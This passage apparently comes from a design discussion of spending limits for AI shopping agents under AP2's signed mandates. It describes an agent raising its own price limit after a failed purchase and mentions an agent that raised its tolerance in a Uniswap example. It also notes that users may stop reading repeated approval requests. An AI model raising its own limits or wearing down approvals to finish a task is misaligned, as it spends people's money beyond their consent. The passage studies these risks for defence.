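A limit protects the person only if the agent can't raise it. An agent whose task is to get the ticket may respond to a failure at $425 by trying $450, much as the agent in the Uniswap example raised its tolerance to get a quote. AP2 prevents this for payments because the person, or a trusted provider acting on their consent, must sign the open mandate, and the agent's own key can only approve purchases within it.

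The agent can still ask the user to approve a higher amount. Someone who has approved $425, $440 and $455 within a few minutes may stop reading the requests. The approval screen could help by showing the first offer beside the new one, for instance "$412 with a suitcase" and "$438 without a suitcase".
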